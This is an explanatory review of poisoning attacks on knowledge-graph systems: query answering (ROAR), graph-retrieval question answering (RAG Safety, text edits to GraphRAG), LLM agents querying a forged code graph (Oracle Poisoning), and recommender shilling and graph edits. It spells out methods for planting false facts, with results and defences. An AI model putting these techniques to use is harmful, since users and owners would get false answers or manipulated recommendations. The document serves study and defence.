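The budget of 100 false facts is 0.1% of the WordNet graph, 0.01% of the cyber-security graph and less than 0.002% of the medical one. Zhao and colleagues changed much larger shares, from 5% to 25%, but ROAR puts all its edits near one pattern. In the medical graph, for example, the anchor is "sore throat", and the chosen answers are "cold" and "throat lozenges".

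### How often the attacks worked

The table gives Hits@5 in per cent on queries that contain the pattern. In the chosen-answer columns, a higher figure means the attack put the attacker's answer in the top five more often. In the wrong-answer columns, a lower figure means the attack removed the correct answer from the top five more often.

| Query | Chosen answer: clean | Facts | Bait | Both | Correct answer: clean | Facts | Bait | Both |
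|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 55 | 63 | 71 | 98 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| Mitigation | 4 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 91 | 61 | 11 | 6 |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 37 | 42 | 52 | 66 | 44 | 19 | 1 |
| Treatment | 10 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 78 | 68 | 60 | 45 |
| Freebase | 0 | 62 | 73 | 88 | 67 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| WordNet | 0 | 50 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 61 | 44 | 30 |

False facts alone worked in every setting, but bait worked better, probably because ROAR tailors bait to each query but uses one set of false facts for all of them. Xi and colleagues also adapted two link-prediction attacks for comparison, and both did much worse than ROAR's false facts. With the same budget, the better of the two put the chosen treatment in the top five for 36% of queries, compared with 86% for ROAR's false facts. Both adapted attacks pulled the anchors towards the chosen answer regardless of the queries in which the anchors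 appear.

The paper's introduction highlights the 97% success rate for treatments, but the chosen treatment came first in fewer queries than that. The corresponding MRR is 0.71. If 97% of the ranks are between 1 and 5, this MRR implies that the chosen treatment ranked first in roughly 44% to 65% of queries. This difference matters more to a program that acts on the top suggestion than to a doctor who reads a list of five.

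Forcing a chosen treatment was easier than removing the correct one. A treatment in the medical graph is linked to 16.2 diagnoses on average, while a mitigation in the cyber-security graph is linked to 0.64 vulnerabilities. Xi and colleagues attribute the different results to this structure. Because treatments have so many links, the attacker can reach the chosen treatment through many diagnoses, but a wrong diagnosis may still lead to the correct treatment.

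### What happened to other queries

Adding false facts, with or without bait, never lowered MRR or Hits@5 by more than 0.05 on queries without the pattern. In the medical system, the largest drop was 0.03. Bait alone cannot affect these queries because it changes neither the graph nor the model. The adapted attacks harmed these queries more, lowering MRR by up to 0.12.

As with the federated attack on chosen facts, monitoring average accuracy would probably not reveal this attack. The averages could also miss larger effects on queries close to the pattern, because most queries in a large graph have little to do with Google Chrome or sore throats. Xi and colleagues do not report a control with random false facts or the variation between training runs. Random facts are unlikely to raise a chosen answer from 0% to 62%, but smaller effects, such as the fall from 78% to 68% for treatments, are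 harder to judge without a control.

### When the attack gets weaker

As the fever example suggests, the results depended on the shape of the query. In the cyber-security system, the combined attack generally became less effective as a query gained more separate paths to its answer. Each added path imposes a condition that the attacker has not altered. Among queries with the same number of paths, longer ones were easier to attack. Xi and colleagues explain that errors build up along the long paths, so those paths constrain the answer only weakly and the short attacked path has the most influence on it.

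Lengthening the pattern itself, by contrast, weakens the attack. ROAR adds false facts near the anchors and builds bait outward from the chosen answer, so both have less influence when more steps separate the anchors from the answer. The combined attack still put the chosen answer in the top five for at least 44% of queries when the pattern was three or four steps long.

In the chosen-answer attacks, adding 200 false facts worked less well than adding fewer, probably because ROAR scores each fact separately and some of the facts counteract each other.

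The attacker's knowledge matters more than the headline results suggest. Results changed little as long as the surrogate graph shared at least half of the victim's facts, or 70% in the cyber-security case, but they fell sharply at lower overlaps. Using the wrong type of model also weakened the attack considerably. When the attacker planned with GQE against a Query2Box victim, false facts alone raised the chosen vulnerability's Hits@5 by 14 percentage points, compared with 50 when the types matched. The combined attack raised it by 34 points, compared with 66. Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR transfers between models, which is fair for the combined attack, but poisoning alone lost most of its effect in this case.

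An attacker with no copy of the graph might rebuild part of it by sending many one-step queries to a public service. Xi and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

### Filtering facts and training on altered queries

Xi and colleagues tried one defence against each route. To counter poisoning, they scored every fact in the graph with the fit formula that ROAR uses and removed those with the lowest scores. This considerably reduced performance on ordinary queries, as measured by Hits@5 (in per cent).

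| Share of facts removed | Vulnerability queries | Diagnosis queries | Freebase queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87 | 70 |
| 10% | 93 | 84 | 66 |
| 30% | 72 | 67 | 48 |

Increasing filtering from 10% to 30% made false facts 23 percentage points less successful at forcing a chosen vulnerability, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy on vulnerability queries by 21 points. Filtering weakened the combined attack less, because bait made up for some of the lost facts.

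The filter is imprecise, since removing 10% of the cyber-security graph deletes about 99,600 facts to catch at most 100 false ones. It may also miss the false facts, because ROAR picks facts that would fit well if the anchor moved as planned. The more successfully they move the anchor, the less likely the filter is to flag them.

To counter bait, Xi and colleagues used ROAR to create an altered version of each training query and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. This made attackers less successful at forcing a chosen answer, especially when the defender trained with more bait items than the attacker used. It helped much less against attacks that only needed a wrong answer, since there are many more ways to cause one. It cannot stop an attack that uses only false facts. The paper gives no figures for how this training affects accuracy on ordinary queries, so the two defences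 cannot be compared on that basis.

### Query answering since 2023

The systems ROAR attacks use methods published between 2015 and 2020, and researchers have since questioned how well such systems handle multi-step queries even on clean data. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) checked which facts a model has to predict in the standard tests. In FB15k-237, 98.1% of the answers to two-step queries require only one predicted fact, because the training graph already contains the other. Only 0.1% of the answers to three-step queries require the model to predict all three facts.

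Gregucci and colleagues therefore built harder benchmarks. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare five query-answering models with a method that needs no training. That method loosens the query, for example by replacing a named player with any player, and ranks candidates by how many paths reach them. On the harder version of FB15k-237, the model CQD had an MRR of 0.467 on one-step queries, 0.044 on two-step queries and 0.024 on three-step queries. Path counting had an MRR of 0.039 on the three-step queries.

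Xi and colleagues removed facts relevant to their test queries before training, yet their clean cyber-security system had an MRR of 0.95 on mitigation queries. Those queries were probably much easier than the ones in the new benchmarks. Accuracy on the hardest queries is already so low that an attacker who merely wants wrong answers gains little. Forcing a chosen answer could still be worthwhile, but it is unknown how well ROAR would do this on such queries.

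Some newer systems do not embed the query. *ROG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to carry out one logical step at a time with facts retrieved from the graph, and saves each list of intermediate answers for the next step. On three-step queries over the NELL995 graph, ROG had an MRR of 0.415, compared with 0.224 for Query2Box and 0.153 for GQE. The reported experiments do not include poisoned graphs. A false fact near an anchor could enter the model's prompt directly, without first changing an embedding, and a wrong intermediate answer would carry over to later steps. An investigator could at least use the saved lists to find the step where the error began.

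Attacks on a shared pattern also target systems that answer questions in ordinary language. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) describes adding a false relation that competes with one in the graph, such as a claim that the Stuxnet malware uses a different technique from the one on record. This affects every question that depends on the original relation. The false claim alone was not enough, because the system could detect that it conflicted with the original.

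*Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) instead alters the questions and measures the damage at each stage of the system. One attack lowered performance on a benchmark of complex questions by 52.22 percentage points, 52.08 of them because the system selected a worse part of the graph to search. If the selected part leaves out the correct answer, better reasoning over it cannot recover that answer.

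## What does a poisoned graph do to question answering?

The queries in the previous section were already in logical form. Most users ask in ordinary language, so a system must first connect their words to the graph. Older systems such as EmbedKGQA turn the question into a vector and use the embedding model's scoring function to pick the answer. In newer ones, a program retrieves facts from the graph and a language model writes an answer from them. Poisoned embeddings directly affect how the older systems score answers. Most of the newer systems contain no graph embeddings, so a false triple can only affect them in some other way.

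### Answering with the scoring function

KEQA, a system covered in the survey *Recent Advances in Automated Question Answering In Biomedical Domain* (2021), answers questions that need a single fact. It predicts vectors for the question's entity and relation, adds them as TransE does, and looks for the answer near the sum. In the first section's example, where a false triple made TransE rank Munich above Ulm, KEQA would return Munich as Einstein's birthplace.

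*Improving Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Saxena, Tripathi and Talukdar, 2020) introduced EmbedKGQA, a system that extends this approach to questions that need several facts.

1. It trains ComplEx on the graph to get a vector for each entity.
2. RoBERTa, a language model, turns the question into a text embedding, and a small network maps that into the graph's vector space. The resulting vector q takes the place of the relation in the scoring function. Training on questions with known answers adjusts q until f(h, q, a) is positive for correct answers a and negative for other entities.
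3. For a new question, the system scores every entity in the graph and returns the highest.

One vector thus represents a whole chain of relations, such as from an actor to a film to its other actors. On large graphs, EmbedKGQA also uses the graph directly. It predicts which relations the question involves and raises the scores of candidates whose shortest path from the question's entity contains them. Without this step, accuracy on WebQSP, a set of Freebase questions, fell from 66.6% to 48.1%. The step may also give an attacker another way to change answers, since a false triple that creates a suitable short path would raise a wrong candidate's score even if no vector changed.

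### Tests with missing facts

Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that poisoned embeddings would harm question answering, but they measured only link prediction. Nobody seems to have published a test of EmbedKGQA or a similar system on poisoned embeddings. (Commonsense question answering uses a different kind of model and is covered in a later section.) The nearest evidence comes from Saxena and colleagues, who studied incomplete graphs rather than attacks and removed half of the graph's triples at random. They compared EmbedKGQA with PullNet, which answers from a part of the graph that it selects for each question. The figures are the percentage of questions for which the top answer was correct. MetaQA's questions are about films.

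| System and graph | MetaQA, one step | MetaQA, two steps | MetaQA, three steps | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKGQA, full graph | 97.5 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| EmbedKGQA, half the triples | 83.9 | 91.8 | 70.3 | 53.2 |
| PullNet, full graph | 97.0 | 99.9 | 91.4 | 68.1 |
| PullNet, half the triples | 65.1 | 52.1 | 59.7 | 50.1 |

EmbedKGQA performs better because embeddings can predict missing links, whereas PullNet cannot return an entity outside the part of the graph it has selected. In a harsher test, Saxena and colleagues removed every triple that directly answered a one-step validation question and took other phrasings of those questions out of the training set, and EmbedKGQA's accuracy was 29.9%.

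The 83.9% in the table looks surprisingly high given that figure. If EmbedKGQA got 97.5% right when the deciding fact survived and 29.9% when it did not, it should get about 64% right after losing half the facts. The higher score may partly reflect questions with several correct answers, where only one has to survive. The training questions may also have revealed missing facts, because in this test they still included other phrasings of the test questions. If so, they would also counteract some false facts in a poisoned graph, since they teach the system correct answers after ComplEx has learned its vectors.

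*Joint Pre-training and Local Re-training* (2023) raised EmbedKGQA's accuracy on WebQSP by replacing its embeddings with better ones, learned with help from other graphs. This is indirect evidence about poisoning, because it shows that EmbedKGQA's answers depend on the quality of the embeddings. Neither study shows how much harm a given number of false triples would do.

### Where newer systems use vectors

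Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant material and puts it in a language model's prompt. It is usually called GraphRAG when the material comes from a graph, though GraphRAG is also the name of a Microsoft system. The table shows which vectors the main designs use to find facts. RoG ("Reasoning on Graphs") is different from the ROG in the previous section.

| System | How it selects facts or answers | Graph embeddings | Text embeddings |
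|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKGQA | Scores every entity as an answer | For all entities | For the question |
| RoG | A language model proposes relation paths, which a program follows in the graph | None | None |
| GCR | A language model chooses among real paths from the question's entity | None | None |
| G-retriever | Looks for entities and relations whose text resembles the question | A vector for the retrieved part, computed for each question | For the search |
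| SubgraphRAG | Rates each triple by its text and its distance from the question's entity | None | For the rating |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, LightRAG | Search a graph that a language model has built from documents | None | For the search |
| Agent with a database tool | Writes an exact database query | None | None |

Some new systems use graph embeddings again. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) combines a language model with ComplEx, which suggests links that are missing from the graph. Poisoned vectors could make ComplEx suggest false links, so the attacks from earlier sections may still matter for such hybrids.

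### Adding false endings to plausible paths

*RAG Safety* comes from largely the same group as the untargeted attack of Zhao and colleagues. The attacker knows the question and can read the graph and add to it, but doesn't know the correct answer and cannot see inside the victim system. GPT-4 first suggests five wrong but plausible answers, which the attacker matches to entities already in the graph. A language model tuned on the graph then proposes relation paths that might answer the question. The attacker follows each path to its last step and adds a triple from there to a wrong answer. If a path leads nowhere, the attacker routes it through a randomly chosen entity.

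One question was about the language of the place that had appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. On the clean graph, RoG followed a path from Bachelet to her nationality, Chile, and from there to Spanish. After the attack, it also retrieved paths in which Chile's languages included Italian, French, Portuguese and Dutch, and one in which Bachelet was German. It answered Italian, German, French and Spanish.

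The attacker adds at most 20 triples per question. The random control adds 20 triples that link the question's entity to arbitrary entities. The experiments cover all 1,628 test questions in WebQSP and 3,531 in CWQ, which contains more complex questions. G-retriever was too slow to test on CWQ. The table shows F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that are returned).

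| System | WebQSP: clean | Random | Attack | CWQ: clean | Random | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | – | – | – |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |

RoG's F1 on WebQSP fell by 46%, but the attacker chose the paths with RoG's own language model. This made RoG unusually easy to attack, as NCRL was when its own rules were used against it. The other three systems' losses, from 10% to 25%, are a better guide to what an outsider could do.

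Most of the harm to RoG came from extra wrong answers. Its precision on WebQSP fell from 74.0% to 34.2%, while its recall fell only from 76.1% to 63.9%. It still returned at least one correct answer for 75.6% of the questions, compared with 85.9% before the attack. How much the extra wrong answers matter depends on whether a user can recognise the correct answer among them.

The attacker's budget is small, about 0.5% of the roughly 4,200 triples in each question's data. However, each question has its own extract from Freebase, and the attacker edits each extract separately. Attacking every WebQSP question in one shared graph could take more than 32,000 false triples, and edits meant for one question might change the answers to others. *RAG Safety* does not test attacks on a shared graph, or any defence.

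### Why a random triple does so little

A false triple can change an answer only if the retriever selects it and the language model then uses it. Random triples usually fail at one of these steps. RoG retrieves only triples on the relation paths it predicts, which excludes most random ones. If it does retrieve a link to a film director for a question about languages, the language model can reject the link because a director is the wrong kind of answer. A triple that ends a predicted path with a real language passes both steps, since it is retrieved and has the same form in the prompt as the true fact beside it.

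Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, provides separate evidence that the path to the answer matters most. The experiments gave language models 50 triples for each of 125 Wikidata questions. Replacing all the triples outside that path with facts about unrelated entities changed F1 by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models had to rely solely on another question's facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. Canedo points out that this was not a poisoning experiment. The unrelated facts contained no rival answer, so the result explains why random additions are harmless but does not measure what a false path would do.

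A system can also answer incorrectly when the retrieved facts include the correct entity. When *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* reworded complex questions, the correct answer was still in 74% of the retrieved parts of the graph, but the system answered only 0.68% of the questions correctly. The retrieved links no longer matched the order of steps in the reworded question. Supplying predicted relation paths to a language model raised accuracy back to 51.4%.

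Paths also matter when a language model builds the graph from documents. *KEPo* (2026) reports that false passages designed for ordinary text retrieval work poorly against such systems because the passages become isolated fragments that rank low in a search. Its attack connects the false claim to the rest of the graph through an invented series of developments that leads from existing knowledge to the claim.

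### Changing a few words in the source text

An attacker may only need to edit existing text. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changing the text before a language model turned it into a graph. Microsoft GraphRAG extracts entities and relations from each passage, merges the results into a graph, divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities, and summarizes each one. It answers questions from these summaries.

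The targeted attack picks a community with a short summary in which the question's main entity is well connected. It then ranks the passages behind that entity and its direct neighbours by importance in the graph, relevance to the question and tone. A language model rewrites the top three so that they support a different answer. The attacker cannot see the victim's graph, so these steps presumably require building a stand-in from the same text. On *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia pages about financial crises, the attack produced the intended answer for an average of 91.3% of the questions, compared with 70.4% for a method designed for ordinary text retrieval.

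The best result was 93.1% on *The Little Prince*, where the attack changed an average of 155 words per question. The paper's introduction reports this result next to a change of only 48 words out of 94,496, but 48 is the smallest number changed for any question about that book.

The other attack is untargeted. It finds pronouns and other expressions that refer back to an entity and makes some of them vaguer. A human reader can still follow the text, but the language model may no longer link two mentions to the same entity, and so may split one well-connected node into several. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words on the page about the Russo-Ukrainian War lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% in Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% in LightRAG, a similar system. Swapping words for synonyms, without regard to what they refer to, lowered accuracy to 85% in both systems.

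These percentages come from few questions. Wen and colleagues wrote 20 to 30 per document, and every accuracy figure is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a test of 20 questions. If the test had 20, Microsoft GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10. That drop is too large to explain by chance, but its true size could be quite different.

The damage to the graph itself is harder to judge. Only 28% of the 379 links in the Microsoft graph remained after 60 word changes. But language models often extract somewhat different entities and relations when they process the same text twice, and Wen and colleagues report no control in which they rebuilt the graph from unedited text. Some of the links may therefore have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the attack.

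They also tried three ways of detecting the edits: a filter for improbable wording, a language model that classified passages as clean or poisoned, and, for the untargeted attack, a comparison of the edited text's meaning with the original's. None had an F1 score above 0.13. All three methods examine only the text, where the edits look harmless, and not the resulting changes to the graph.

### Agents that query a graph

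In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that look up facts by writing their own database queries. The agents query a graph of computer code with 42 million nodes, which records facts such as which functions call one another. The database returns exact matches, so the lookup uses neither graph embeddings nor text embeddings.

In the main scenario, an attacker with permission to write to the database added three nodes, including one for a safety check that did not exist in the code. Before the attack, an agent had said it could not confirm that the code was protected against SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases. With the false nodes in place, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the same question 30 times each, and they accepted that the code was protected in all 269 completed runs. Models also accepted the false claim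 in all 270 runs of a scenario with a fake new version of a software package.

The 539 out of 539 result comes from repeating two questions, so it shows that the models respond consistently but is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a wide range of false facts. The raters also counted six hedged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as acceptance. Without those, its acceptance rate in the main scenario was 80%.

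When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked three of the models for a general security analysis instead of a yes or no, acceptance of the false data fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. Acceptance was 0% when the false nodes had suspicious names, and between 15% and 32% when they had reasonable names but other signs of trouble, such as a wrong file extension. GPT-5.1 rejected the false data every time it appeared as text in the prompt and accepted it every time it came from a tool.

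An agent that can consult only the graph has little reason to doubt a well-made forgery. In the study, giving agents a second tool that searched the actual source code reduced acceptance of the forgery from 100% to 0% for two models and 25% for a third, in about ten runs each. Telling agents to verify everything had no effect. Asking them whether a particular node might be forged exposed the forgery in at least 97% of runs, but the defender has to know which node to ask about. A general request to reconsider the evidence raised as many doubts about clean data as about poisoned data.

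Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend giving agents read-only access to the database. This prevents anyone from altering the graph through the agent's connection, but an attacker could still poison the sources used to build the graph.

### When a model already knows better

A language model can recognise a false fact if it conflicts with what the model learned in training. RoG's model retrieved the claims about Dutch and Portuguese in Chile but left them out of its answer. In *Oracle Poisoning*, models mostly rejected false nodes that presented obviously insecure code as an approved pattern, with acceptance rates between 0% and 20%. But they had not learned in training whether a particular safety check existed in a private code base.

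Canedo's experiments show how much the answers depend on this knowledge. When the models received another question's facts but could use their own knowledge, F1 was 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Developers often tell a model to use only the supplied facts, to stop it from making things up. When no facts were supplied, this instruction lowered F1 from 0.299 to 0.035. The instruction may therefore also suppress the knowledge a model would need to recognize a false triple.

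Even when a language model already knows the well-known facts, this gives it limited protection against well-chosen false ones. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, add false facts to a company's graph so that a stolen copy is useless. Authorised users have a secret key that lets their system filter out the false facts. Without the key, between 94% and 96% of previously correct answers became wrong, across four language models and four sets of questions. In some of the exceptions, the model saw both a true and a false release year for a film and picked the true one, sometimes despite being told to use only the retrieved facts. Wang and colleagues expect even fewer exceptions with private data, which a model cannot have learned in training. Their budget is much larger than that of *RAG Safety*, because they choose where to add false facts so that every link has an altered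 entity at one end or both.

### How much carries over from attacks on embeddings

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that each attack on graph retrieval has its own test data and its own definition of success. The percentages above therefore cannot be used to rank the attacks, and they are even less comparable with losses of MRR. It is easier to compare how the attacks work.

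Anything that shifts entity vectors should affect EmbedKGQA's answers, though perhaps not in proportion to the loss in link prediction, because the network that encodes the questions trains on the poisoned vectors and may learn to compensate for some of the shift.

When a system retrieves triples, a false one can change an answer as soon as it is in the graph, and deleting it undoes the damage. An embedding isn't affected until the owners retrain the model. Genuine facts also offer less protection in retrieval. In the Einstein example, nine of them held his vector almost in place, but a prompt doesn't average its facts, so a false claim about Chile's languages can succeed however many true facts the graph contains about Chile. The harm is more local, though, because a false triple affects only the questions that retrieve it, while moving an entity's vector affects every prediction about that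 entity.

In both settings, however, false triples do more damage when they fit a pattern. Zhao and colleagues' rule-guided additions work because the model learns the same false rule from many triples. In *RAG Safety*, a single false triple can be enough because the rest of the path is already in the graph.

Embedding models can also help an attacker choose triples. Wang and colleagues use link-prediction models to find plausible false facts by taking the highest-ranked tails other than the correct one. Memariani and colleagues report that adding such triples did the least harm to link prediction and sometimes improved it. Wang and colleagues also invent entities, and their results do not separate the two kinds of false fact. Still, high-scoring false triples may mislead a language model without lowering MRR, so an owner who checks a graph only by link prediction could miss them.

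## How are recommender systems attacked through a knowledge graph?

A recommender system predicts which films, books or products a user will like. It relies mainly on interactions, the records of what each user has clicked on, bought or rated. Many items have few interactions and new ones have none, so some recommenders also learn from a knowledge graph. If a user likes a film and the graph links it to a director, the recommender can suggest the director's other films, even those nobody has rated.

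A seller who wants more people to see a product can exploit such a graph in two ways. The seller can use the graph to find out which products go together, then create fake users whose interactions favour the product. Or the seller can change the graph itself by adding false facts or deleting true ones. Papers about attacks with knowledge graphs cover both methods, but the methods require different access. Creating fake users takes only accounts on the platform, and it can work even against a recommender that has no knowledge graph.

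### How an item's vector draws on its neighbours

A recommender can train TransE or a similar model on the graph and use the vectors as extra information about its items. *Knowledge Graph Convolutional Networks for Recommender Systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) instead presents KGCN, a model that computes each item's vector from its neighbours in the graph and learns all its parameters from users' interactions. KGCN scores item v for user u in four steps.

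1. Rate each relation for this user. The rating is u · r, which multiplies the user's vector and the relation's vector position by position and adds up the products. Someone who picks films by director would have a high rating for "directed by".
2. Turn the ratings of the item's links into weights that add up to 1. If the link to entity e has rating π(e), its weight is w(e) = exp(π(e)) / Σ exp(π(e′)), where the sum runs over all the item's links.
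3. Average the neighbours' vectors with these weights: n = Σ w(e) e.
4. Combine the result with the item's own vector: v′ = g(W(v + n) + b), where W and b hold learned numbers and g is a fixed non-linear function. The score is u · v′.

The same film therefore has a different vector for each user. KGCN can repeat the averaging to include the neighbours' neighbours, but this soon stops helping. With four rounds, its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing on all three datasets. KGCN samples a fixed number of neighbours for each entity to limit the computation.

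| | MovieLens-20M (films) | Book-Crossing (books) | Last.FM (musicians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 16,954 | 20,003 | 3,846 |
| Facts in the graph | 499,474 | 60,787 | 15,518 |
| Facts per item | 29 | 3 | 4 |
| Neighbours sampled | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Rounds of averaging | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC, best model without a graph | 0.963 | 0.691 | 0.778 |
| AUC, KGCN | 0.978 | 0.738 | 0.794 |

AUC is the chance that the model scores an item the user liked above one the user has not interacted with, so random guessing gives 0.5. KGCN's lead in AUC over the better of two models without a graph is largest for books, at 0.047, and only about 0.015 for films and musicians. At least in these tests, most of KGCN's accuracy comes from the user-item interactions.

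### Fake users built with a graph's help

A shilling attack inserts fake user profiles into a recommender system. Suppose a fake user interacts with a popular film and an obscure one. Training pulls the fake user's vector towards both films' vectors and theirs towards it, which brings the two films closer together. The recommender then scores the obscure film higher for real users who like the popular one.

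The attacker has to decide which items to put in each profile. Semantic-aware shilling, an idea from 2020, uses a public knowledge graph to pick items that resemble the promoted one. Merra, Anelli and colleagues, in *Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness*, later used two finer measures of how closely a graph connects two items. Katz relatedness adds up the paths between them and counts longer paths for less. Exclusivity gives more weight to a link that few other entities share. In its usual definition, the exclusivity of a link from x to y through relation r is

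1 / (number of r-links from x + number of r-links to y − 1)

If a film has one director, who has made ten films, the link between them scores 1 / (1 + 10 − 1) = 0.1. If the film has two genres, including drama, and the graph contains 5,000 dramas, its link to drama scores about 0.0002. Two films by the same director therefore count as much more closely related than two dramas, which fits most viewers' idea of similarity.

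KGAttack, which appeared at the KDD conference in 2022, uses reinforcement learning to build a profile one item at a time. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which decisions earn the highest reward. The attacker does not know the recommender's design or training data, but can read the public graph of the items' attributes.

1. The program turns the items chosen so far into a vector. It uses the graph for this, so profiles with similar attributes get similar vectors.
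2. One network picks an anchor item, which can be the promoted item itself.
3. The program collects items close to the anchor in the graph, and a second network adds one of them to the profile.
4. The attacker submits finished profiles and asks the recommender for new recommendations. The more often the promoted item appears, the higher the reward, and both networks adjust their choices accordingly.

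The graph keeps the search manageable. In a catalogue of 3,500 films, there are about 10³⁵ ways to choose ten films in sequence. If the graph narrows each choice to 50 candidates, about 10¹⁷ sequences remain. Most of the excluded sequences would combine unrelated films.

The tests ran KGAttack on film, book and music data against three recommenders: PinSage, a graph neural network; NeuMF, which combines user and item vectors in a neural network; and KGCN. KGAttack promoted items more successfully than attacks that built their fake user profiles without a knowledge graph. NeuMF doesn't use a knowledge graph, so in that test the graph can only have helped the attacker choose what to put in the profiles. Guarding a recommender's own graph would therefore not stop this attack. Keeping the graph secret would not help much either, because facts about films and books are public.

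### Fewer accounts and newer recommenders

Fake accounts take money and effort to create, and a large number of them may attract attention. Earlier shilling attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. *IndirectAD* (2025), which needs no knowledge graph, reduces this to between 0.05% and 0.1%. On a platform with a million users, that means 500 to 1,000 fake accounts instead of at least 10,000. The fake users first promote a trigger item that suits the intended audience, then interact with both the trigger and the item the attacker wants to sell.

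Some attacks apply similar ideas to recommenders built on language models. *AlignPoison* (2026) targets generative recommenders and promotes an item only when a trigger is present, normally a popular item in the user's history. The attacker can add a limited share of invented histories to the training data, query the recommender and see the whole catalogue. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker creates a few fake accounts and sees only some of the real interactions, such as purchases that customers have publicly reviewed. The attacker cannot see the platform's instructions to the language model.

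Neither attack edits a knowledge graph, but *AlignPoison* studies which other items to place around the trigger in a fake history. KGAttack used a graph to solve much the same problem, so a graph of item attributes might also help an attacker against these newer systems.

### Editing the recommender's own graph

In *Poisoning attacks against knowledge graph-based recommendation systems using deep reinforcement learning*, Wu, Chen and Huang (2022) add and delete facts in the graph instead of changing the users. Their goal is to make a recommender trained on the altered graph suggest one chosen item to as many people as possible. They point out that recommenders' graphs usually come from third parties, so outsiders may be able to plant false links in them.

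A small example with KGCN shows why a link can do this. Take a user with the vector (1, 0), so that an item's score is simply the first number in its vector, and leave out W, b and g to keep the arithmetic short. The promoted film's own first number is 0.2. It has two links, to a director at 0 and a genre at 0.4. For this user, a director link weighs three times as much as any other. The film's neighbours contribute

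(3 × 0 + 1 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.1

and its score is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A rival film scores 0.6. The attacker now adds a false link to a second director, whose first number is 1 because this user loves the director's work. The neighbours' contribution becomes

(3 × 0 + 1 × 0.4 + 3 × 1) / 7 = 0.49

and the film scores 0.69, ahead of its rival. The table compares this with other edits.

| Change to the film's links | Film's score (rival: 0.60) |
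|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Add the false director | 0.69 |
| Add a false genre with the same vector as that director | 0.48 |
| Delete the true director | 0.60 |
| Delete the true director and add the false one | 1.05 |
| Add the false director to a film with eight more true links | 0.48 |

In the last row, the eight extra links lead to actors at 0.1, each with the same weight as the genre. The film's score before the attack is still 0.30, but the extra links dilute the false director's effect enough to keep the film behind its rival. The Einstein example showed the same dilution in TransE, though there the false fact moved a vector through training. In KGCN, a new link enters the average directly, so the score can change without retraining if a service recomputes its item vectors from an updated graph.

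The effect also depends on the user. For someone with the opposite taste, whose vector is (−1, 0), the false director lowers the film's score from −0.50 to −0.64. To reach as many people as possible, an attacker needs to link the film to an entity that many of them like, through a relation that matters to them.

### Finding a good combination of edits

In the example, deleting the true director raises the score by 0.30 and adding the false one raises it by 0.39, but doing both raises it by 0.75. An attacker who rated each edit separately would underestimate their combined effect. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a series of decisions. At each step, their program takes the current recommendations and the promoted item as input and estimates the effects of possible additions and deletions.

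Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, describe the method as Q-learning. In its standard form, Q-learning estimates the value of edit a to graph s as

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate gain, s′ is the graph after the edit, and the last term is the value of the best edit that could follow. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later gains count. Deleting the true director can then earn credit for the larger gain that it makes possible.

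Wu and colleagues found that the strategy raised the chosen item's rank in recommendation lists on a film dataset and a fund dataset. A higher rank does not necessarily make an item more visible, since someone who sees ten suggestions will still not see a film that climbs from 3,000th place to 300th.

KGCN's sampling also makes an attack harder. An average film in MovieLens-20M has 29 facts, and KGCN samples four neighbours, so one false link has a 4 in 30 chance (13%) of being sampled. With ten false links, the chance that at least one is sampled rises to 71%. Books and musicians have fewer facts than the number of neighbours KGCN samples, so it samples some links more than once. If the draws are independent, a single false link is sampled about 90% of the time for an average book and 83% for an average musician, so the same edit should again have more effect in a sparse graph.

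Retraining can also weaken the attack. KGCN learns an item's own vector from interactions, so if many users have passed over the film, training can adjust that vector to offset the false director. A new film has few interactions to drive this correction. Graph edits should therefore work best on obscure items, which are also the ones that a seller has most reason to promote. However, in experiments on related recommenders that use a language model, attackers changed items' tags and descriptions, and obscure items were harder to manipulate than popular ones. Those attacks changed text rather than links, so it is still unclear whether obscure items are easier to manipulate through a graph.

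### What happens to the other recommendations

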